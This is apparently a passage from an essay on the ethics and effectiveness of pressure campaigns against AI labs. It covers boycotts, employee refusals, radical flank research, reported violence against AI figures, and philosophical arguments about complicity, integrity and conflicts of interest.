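The argument that another supplier will step in is most convincing when the customer has plenty of money and several companies sell similar products. Police forces could buy face recognition elsewhere after Amazon suspended its sales, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A replacement only partly makes up for the loss of a supplier if it arrives late, costs more or works less well. Other companies took over Project Maven, but Google's departure may have delayed it.

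Pressure on one company doesn't always shift work to a rival. When OpenAI released former employees from their ban on criticism, there was no work for a rival to take over, because the demand concerned how OpenAI treated its own people. Google's censored search engine for China also had no obvious successor.

Partial displacement can reverse the result of the example. If Careful loses 20 points of the work and half of that stops instead of moving to Reckless, Reckless ends up with 60 points instead of 70, and total risk falls to 6.6 per cent instead of rising to 7.6 per cent.

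Campaigners can answer the argument from competition by making the same demand of the whole industry, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did by addressing the US government. A campaign against one company can also lead to a rule for all of them. Supporters of the ChatGPT boycott have compared it with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, in which Black residents of the Alabama city refused to ride its segregated buses. Concentrating on one bus company made that protest easy to understand and join. But the residents returned to the buses only after federal courts had struck down the segregation laws, so the comparison supports pairing a boycott with legal action.

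Another reply is to raise costs for every lab, as opponents of data centres do. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects, worth a combined $98 billion, between April and June 2025. Developers may move some of those projects to other towns, but the delay and the search for a new site still cost them money. But most of the residents object to the strain on electricity and water supplies, so a lab cannot satisfy them by testing its models more carefully.

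Rivals may also copy a concession. If Reckless adopted a small part of Careful's new methods and its figure fell from 10 to 9 per cent, total risk in the worst row of the table would drop from 7.6 to 6.9 per cent, just below the starting point. Rivals followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies, and OpenAI matched its promise about outside evaluators, but neither OpenAI nor Google joined it in refusing the Pentagon's terms. So far rivals have copied the less demanding promises, as we would expect from the argument about competition.

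### What campaigners can lose

The AI safety community has mostly worked through insiders, and open conflict puts the gains from that approach at risk. Transformer credits the approach with influencing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and the British government's AI Security Institute. Trump has since revoked the order, and the EU has postponed parts of its Act. Transformer also says that researchers inside the labs have won large amounts of computing power for safety work, but OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the share the company had promised.

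The most direct downside of pressure is lost access. METR and Apollo Research can examine systems inside the labs because the labs let them in. If either organisation joined a hiring boycott, it might lose that access, and the public would lose its reports. Fear of losing access can also make an evaluator soften its criticism, even if the community never campaigns.

A campaign can alienate employees who share some of its organisers' worries. They may take an attack on their lab as an attack on themselves, particularly if critics call everyone there reckless. Alex Turner's attempt to change Google's Pentagon contract depended on private conversations with senior colleagues, who might have refused to meet him if they had expected the conversations to become public.

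Colleagues may also trust each other less. Leaks have helped several campaigns, but a lab that fears leaks restricts information, and its staff become careful about what they say in meetings. If Korbak is right that his former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to talk to outside organisations, campaigners will find it harder to learn what to ask for.

A public demand that fails can reveal weakness. Google's managers could see how few employees had signed the letter against classified military work compared with the Maven protest. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said the group's protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Organisers can reduce the risk by counting their supporters privately before they threaten anything, and by starting with a demand the lab could easily meet.

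### Cooperation or opposition

The AI safety community has argued about how hostile to be toward the labs since OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in November 2023. Soon afterwards, a forum writer whose job was to present a friendly face for AI safety argued that the community had been too accommodating. In the writer's view, Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had influenced the outcome partly because they could hurt the company, while the community had relied on goodwill and board seats. The writer compared the community's dealings with the labs to a repeated game, in which a player who never retaliates gives the others less reason to cooperate.

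The writer wanted measured pressure and still put cooperation first. Suggestions included an open letter, a professional investigation of the allegations against Altman and requests for closer government scrutiny. One respondent warned that Altman had far more political experience than the people proposing to challenge him, and advised them to choose easier targets. The respondent also said that some of the proposals were aggressive and that their supporters should admit it. This criticism was fair, because few chief executives would see a paid investigation of their past as measured.

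Another reply was that the defeat had happened inside OpenAI, where many people stood to gain from faster growth, and that politicians had different incentives. Two state attorneys general later played a part in OpenAI's restructuring, which gave this argument some support.

In a separate exchange, another forum writer wanted the community to be quicker to treat labs as enemies, while remaining polite and professional. The writer complained that members had helped the labs while disliking them, by introducing a founder to an investor, recommending jobs and doing safety research that improved commercial products. The writer thought they would have hesitated to help if they had clearly seen the labs as enemies. The person replying was willing to be more negative about OpenAI but not to loosen standards of evidence, and argued that a community's criticism is more effective when its standards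 are strict.

These positions differ more in how much help the community would keep giving the labs than in tone. Someone who favours gentle pressure keeps supplying researchers and advice, but may threaten to withdraw them. The threat fails if managers think nobody will carry it out. Someone who treats the labs as opponents withdraws the help at once, and so has less left to bargain with.

### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

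Many movements contain a radical flank, a group with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. It may make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or discredit them by association. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that radical action helped the moderate ones, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). It is hard to tell from such records how much the radicals contributed and how much was due to other events at the time.

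*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about an activist group whose tactics and aims varied between participants, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the animal rights study, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic, doused streets and meat lorries with blood, and sometimes advocated violence. In the climate study, it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

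| Average support for the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate | 69.31 | 73.15 |

The two studies used different scales, but the gain in each was small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims without radical tactics made no consistent difference. The radical groups themselves lost support. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them.

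In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) showed people invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. The groups were either both peaceful, both violent or one of each. Among 485 people in Britain, the peaceful group gained support when a violent one appeared beside it. Among 455 people in the United States, the main effect was that the violent group lost support. Dasch and colleagues also reviewed studies of real events in which the wider movement fared worse. Violent protests over civil rights moved some white American voters towards the Republicans, and Green parties won fewer votes near places where activists had committed environmental sabotage.

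More recent work on climate protest is somewhat more favourable. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint reduced support for the group responsible but not for the wider movement. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examined a real campaign by Just Stop Oil that disrupted traffic on the motorway around London. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. There were also signs of polarisation, as people who had felt little sympathy for moderate groups tended to become less favourable to climate policies.

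All of this research measured public opinion, and none of it tested whether a company changed its conduct. The findings may apply to a customer boycott or a campaign for a new law, but they are a weaker guide to how a lab's employees would react, especially if the employees were the ones under attack.

### Threats and violence against AI companies

AI companies and their supporters have faced a few violent incidents. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told the police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, and he was still missing in April 2026.

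On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, setting the gate on fire but hurting nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder. At a hearing in July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the house, but it was unclear whether anyone had aimed at Altman.

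Four days before the petrol bomb, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Police had reported no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The Exame article summarises *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a CSIS study in which McCabe (2026) concluded that opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism but found no coordinated campaign.

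The attack on Altman's home produced no known concession from OpenAI, but it led to peaceful campaigners being blamed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he said the community needed to work actively against radicalisation, because people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post by a campaigner against AI risk, argues on practical grounds that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement.

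PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, but he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one was "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

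In AI, moderate groups may find it harder to benefit from a contrast with radicals than they did in the experiments. Simpson and colleagues warned that opponents could weaken or reverse the effect by persuading the public that the factions are one group. The names PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse, and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled them because they wanted to break the law, and that PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messages closely. Simpson and colleagues thought that such open separation might strengthen the contrast. PauseAI still had to answer for what a stranger had written on its server, however.

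## Whether such pressure is right

PauseAI and Stop AI agreed with their critics that the firebombing of Altman's home was wrong. Lawful pressure is harder to judge. A campaign can succeed and still treat people unfairly, and a person may be right to refuse a job even if the refusal achieves nothing.

### Refusing work that will go ahead anyway

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, gives the best-known example in this debate, an invented chemist named George. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without him and the job would otherwise go to someone who would push the research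 forward with more zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges an act by how much good it does, would tell George to accept the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would probably advance more slowly. People who defend taking a job at an AI lab often make the same argument, that if one person turns the job down, someone else will take it.

Williams thought George should refuse. He objected to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that were true, George's duty would depend on other people's plans, and he could refuse with a clear conscience only if the zealous candidate found another job. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If George has built his life around a cause, he cannot treat it as one preference to weigh against everyone else's. Demanding that he drop it whenever that would produce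 better results overall is, Williams wrote, "an attack on his integrity".

Williams argued that calling George self-indulgent for keeping his conscience clear while others suffer the consequences assumes the utilitarian view from the start. George's reluctance is more than an unpleasant feeling, because it expresses his belief that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish does not show that this belief is false.

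Williams thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim kills one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept. He gave no rule for distinguishing the two cases, but suggested it may matter that the people at risk are real and standing in front of Jim.

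The argument for joining a lab is therefore stronger the more a person's situation resembles Jim's. Security staff are closer to Jim because the benefit of their work is fairly definite, while a junior engineer who hopes to gain influence in a few years is closer to George. People who think AI threatens everyone alive can say that far more is at stake than in Jim's case, but unlike Jim, they cannot know what their choice would save.

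The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* (2005) describes three common replies to Williams. Some utilitarians revise their theory so that people may give extra weight to their own commitments. Others accept that morality may require people to sacrifice their integrity in a world full of preventable suffering. The most influential reply is that a sincere utilitarian would lose no integrity by taking the job, because doing the most good is his deepest commitment. This reply fits many people in the AI safety community. Someone whose deepest aim is to prevent a catastrophe can join a lab without losing integrity, even if a friend with the same fears could not.

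Integrity is also a poor basis for telling others what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Williams's account allows people to do horrific things with their integrity intact. A weapons engineer who believes that deterrence prevents wars may be acting on conviction just as George is. George's reason for turning down the job doesn't apply to a chemist who doesn't share his convictions. Campaigners who urge other people to refuse therefore have to show that the work itself is wrong.

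Philosophers of complicity try to explain how someone can share in a wrong without making a difference to it. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz argued that each was accountable for what they did together, because each had intentionally joined in. On this view, an engineer can be complicit in a lab's conduct even if the lab could easily have hired someone else.

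Being complicit in harm may still be better than withdrawing. In 1994 aid agencies found that organisers of the Rwandan genocide controlled refugee camps in Zaire and were diverting some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other agencies stayed to keep refugees alive. An agency could admit that its presence helped the killers and still think it right to stay. A safety researcher can make a similar argument for staying at an AI lab, but then has to show that the work there does enough good to justify the complicity.

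### What a pledge requires

A person who has made a public promise is less free to weigh costs and benefits. In 2018 Jeff Dean, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that they could not keep this pledge while still building models for Google after it signed its Pentagon contract. Google had given up its power to restrict how the military used the models, and Turner argues that not seeing how they were used would not absolve anyone of responsibility.

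Writing in Transformer, Turner says a signatory in this position has three honest choices: explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. He thinks a pledge is supposed to bind people even when keeping it requires sacrifice. If signatories stay and say nothing, he argues, companies and governments learn that they can ignore the next pledge too.

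Dean and Hassabis could answer that a general-purpose model is not a weapon, and that the contract says neither side intends the model to be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis has also said that people who draw firm lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. This view has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists rigidity and dogmatism, along with hypocrisy and weakness of will, among the traits that can undermine integrity.

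But a person who has changed their mind can say so. Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 post that removed Google's bans on weapons and surveillance, then told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed. He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Turner's argument is stronger here, because Google had named specific things it would not do and then deleted those commitments.

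### Employees and elected governments

Many officials and executives think it is wrong for a company's staff to decide which lawful policies the armed forces may carry out, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not Google's engineers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described its 2026 agreements with eight technology companies as a declaration of their support for the armed services "for all lawful use cases". Hassabis has defended such work by saying that the world has become much more dangerous.

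Supporters of staff campaigns may also object to how other employees would use the same power. If engineers may block a policy because they think it immoral, engineers with different politics could refuse to help defend an ally under attack. An army that depends on its suppliers' consent may also lose that consent in the middle of a war.

The main reply is that nobody owes a government their labour. Without conscription, someone who declines to join the army has not overruled the legislature, and neither has an engineer who declines to work on a targeting system. The government can hire other people, build its own system, or ask the legislature for power to compel companies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president require businesses to put defence orders first, though it is unclear whether he could use it to make a lab remove a model's safeguards.

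Voters have not approved every lawful use of AI. Congress has never banned agencies from analyzing personal data they buy from brokers, for example. An employee who refuses to help with that is filling a gap in the law, at least until Congress has debated the matter.

This defence is most convincing when employees only withhold their own work or ask their company to turn down a contract. It is weaker when a company sells a model and keeps control over its use, because a supplier with few competitors can then shape government policy. It fails if staff secretly weaken a system they have agreed to deliver, because they would be deceiving an elected government, and soldiers might rely on the system without knowing about the fault.

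Turner tried to meet the democratic objection in the contract terms he drafted for Google. They required human control over each use of force and forbade AI profiling of people not already identified as subjects of an investigation, but allowed missile defence. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal advice supporting a particular use, then decide whether to take part. Google could also drop the limits if Congress passed substantial legislation on these uses.

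That last provision gives elected representatives a say, but Google's chief scientist and a large majority of its review body would still have to agree to drop the limits. A defence official could fairly object that a company should not vote on whether to respect a new law. Turner could answer that a law permitting a use does not oblige Google to sell for that use.

### Blaming people for their employer's conduct

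Some campaigners want to stigmatise lab employees as well as the labs. Their best argument is that moral judgements are usually about people. If the AI safety community says a lab is endangering every child alive but treats its staff as ordinary friends and neighbours, outsiders may conclude that the community does not believe its own warnings.

Others in the community accept that the work may be terrible but object to calling everyone who does it evil. A person can do great harm in one job without being cruel or dishonest elsewhere. People who have been called evil also find it harder to change their minds gradually, because they would first have to accept an awful description of themselves.

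In *Collective Responsibility* (1968), Hannah Arendt argued that guilt is personal and depends on what someone did, while members of a political community share responsibility for what it does in their name. By analogy, a lab's employees might have a duty to speak up about a military contract without being guilty of signing it. How much anyone can fairly ask of them depends on what they knew, chose and could change.

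| Person | Knew | Chose | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Usually a lot about the risks | To join the lab, often in order to reduce them | Some safeguards, but seldom the lab's strategy |
| Capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful | A lot about the models, and sometimes little about the risks | This work over many other well-paid jobs | The speed of progress, especially if hard to replace |
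| Cleaner | Mostly what is in the news | A job, perhaps from a short list | Nothing about the models |
| Someone who left in protest | As much as the colleagues who stayed | To join, and later to give up the job | Little from inside any more, but can still speak publicly |

Applied literally, a rule against hiring anyone who has worked at OpenAI would cover its cleaners, who have done nothing blameworthy. Few of the rule's supporters can intend that. They object to certain kinds of work, so they should specify which kinds.

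Capabilities researchers deserve the most criticism. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* defended safety staff but said that choosing capabilities work seemed wrong, since most machine learning engineers have many other options. The writer judged people with fewer options less harshly, having heard from technology workers, especially from marginalised groups, who could not afford to turn down jobs they considered harmful.

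A capabilities researcher's beliefs about the risk also matter, but they can't be the only test. One person in the same discussion recalled meeting an Anthropic developer who put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, worked on capabilities and seemed to have thought little about safety. If the story is accurate, that developer needs a much better justification than a colleague who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny. But if critics blame only those who admit the danger, they reward people for not thinking about it. Someone whose work might do enormous harm has a duty to look into serious warnings, so critics can reasonably start by asking whether the researcher has done that.

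Safety researchers are the hardest case to judge, because they may understand the danger better than anyone, yet their work may also help the lab sell its products. A critic in the forum discussion judged people more harshly if they did capabilities work under a safety label, which seems fair if they knew the label was misleading. A researcher who can describe a real safeguard they improved has a good answer, even if the critic would have chosen differently.

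Someone who left in protest can still be asked about their earlier work, but they have also done what campaigners wanted. Turner was unemployed when he published his essay and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. An employer that rejected him solely because of his years at DeepMind would be punishing him for Google's decision even though he had quit over it. That would be unjust to him and would also discourage others from leaving.

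### When pressure distorts judgement

Robert Nozick, in *Coercion* (1969), distinguished threats from offers by whether the proposal would leave someone worse off than they could expect to be in the normal course of events. By this standard, a lab's managers may well feel threatened when staff plan to resign together. But employees are entitled to leave, so their threat does not wrong the company. Unions and employers routinely bargain this way.

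An individual is more vulnerable to such pressure than a company. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that we may avoid people whose conduct we dislike, but should not "parade the avoidance". He was discussing faults that mainly harm the person who has them, and he allowed harsher treatment of people who injure others. A campaigner who thinks lab staff endanger everyone can therefore claim that Mill's rules permit harsher treatment of them. But the two sides dispute whether the staff do endanger everyone, and no court hears the evidence before the punishment begins. Even if each critic imposes only a small penalty, such as withdrawing an invitation, the person targeted may lose most of their friends.

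Waheed Hussain had a similar worry about customers in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). Consumers who use their buying power to change society are in effect making rules for other people, without the open debate and equal votes that make legislation fair. Hussain accepted such campaigns if they respect basic liberties, aim at a reasonable idea of the common good, and prepare the way for legislation instead of replacing it. Campaigners can reply that companies also use money to shape society, often with less debate, which is a good reason to allow boycotts but doesn't excuse unfair ones.

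Pressure does most damage when it changes what people say they believe. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees integrity as standing up for one's best judgement among people who are trying to work out what is worth doing. People who hide or recant their views to avoid a penalty deprive everyone else of that judgement. If safety researchers expect to lose their friends unless they call their lab reckless, their criticism of the lab becomes weaker evidence. Labs create the opposite bias, and Turner mentions employees' shares, their ties to colleagues and a self-image that depends on the company as sources of it.

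Blame can also be dishonest, as when a campaigner stigmatises junior engineers because it might slow recruitment, without believing that they deserve it. This tactic works only if the engineers do not know the real reason, since, as Williams observed, blame loses its effect or backfires when the people blamed think it unfair. In one forum argument about stigma, an OpenAI safety researcher said that comparisons with a Nazi official did not make him want to engage with the people making them.

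Turner's campaign at Google shows that someone can apply pressure and still try to be honest. Before his lunch with Dean, he read no more than one article about Dean, so that he would not unconsciously tailor his arguments to Dean's personality. The petition he organised opposed only the surveillance of Americans, and he later regretted asking for so little. But a footnote let Dean see that many signatories objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone and had left this out of the request to improve their chances.

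### Campaigners with a stake in a rival

An Anthropic shareholder who urges people to boycott OpenAI stands to gain if OpenAI loses staff or customers, but may still be right about OpenAI. This conflict of interest matters much more when readers have to trust the campaigner's account of private conversations than when they can check the accusation, for example by reading a published contract.

Such campaigners should at least disclose the interest wherever they make the accusation, but disclosure may not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when their interest was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

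People who lead a campaign or choose its target have a stronger duty than other participants to deal with conflicts of interest. If they own shares in an AI lab, they could sell them or leave decisions about its rivals to others. Organisations that accept money from a lab or its major shareholders should say so and let someone without that tie decide which companies to criticise. Campaigners should also be willing to make the same demands of a lab in which they have an interest.

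Amodei has asked Anthropic's recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. This may improve those companies' conduct, but it also advertises Anthropic. He has been open about the request, which is to his credit. The practice would be fairer if Anthropic also published the safety reasons candidates give for turning it down.

People who defend the labs should also disclose their conflicts of interest. An OpenAI employee who calls a boycott unfair, for example, may own shares that would lose value if it succeeded.

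### Terms that both sides could accept

Defenders and critics of pressure could probably agree to a campaign that met the following conditions.

- It makes a specific demand that the company is able to meet, and stops if the company meets it.
- Its organisers tell the truth about the company, the number of their supporters and their own interests.
- Participants withhold their own work, money or help. They do not threaten anyone's safety or secretly damage a product.
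- Most of the pressure falls on the people who make the decision, and anyone who leaves the company can do so without a lasting penalty.
- If the dispute is about government policy, the campaigners also seek a law. They accept that the legislature may decide against them, though they may still refuse to do the work themselves.
- They make the same demand of every lab that behaves in the same way, including any lab that pays them or in which they own shares.

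The campaign against OpenAI's exit agreements comes close to meeting all of these conditions. It concerned a particular clause that the company could remove, and no junior employee had to suffer. A permanent ban on hiring former lab staff fails at least two of them, because the lab can do nothing to end the ban and former staff bear the penalty for the rest of their careers.

The letter asking Google to refuse all classified military work is more divisive. Its demand was clear and Google could have met it, but someone who thinks companies should support any lawful defence policy would still object. That person might accept an individual's right to refuse the work, which DeepMind's union organisers have also requested. The demand that the labs stop building advanced AI altogether is specific, but a company would have to give up its main business to meet it, so its managers are unlikely to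 regard any campaign for it as fair.
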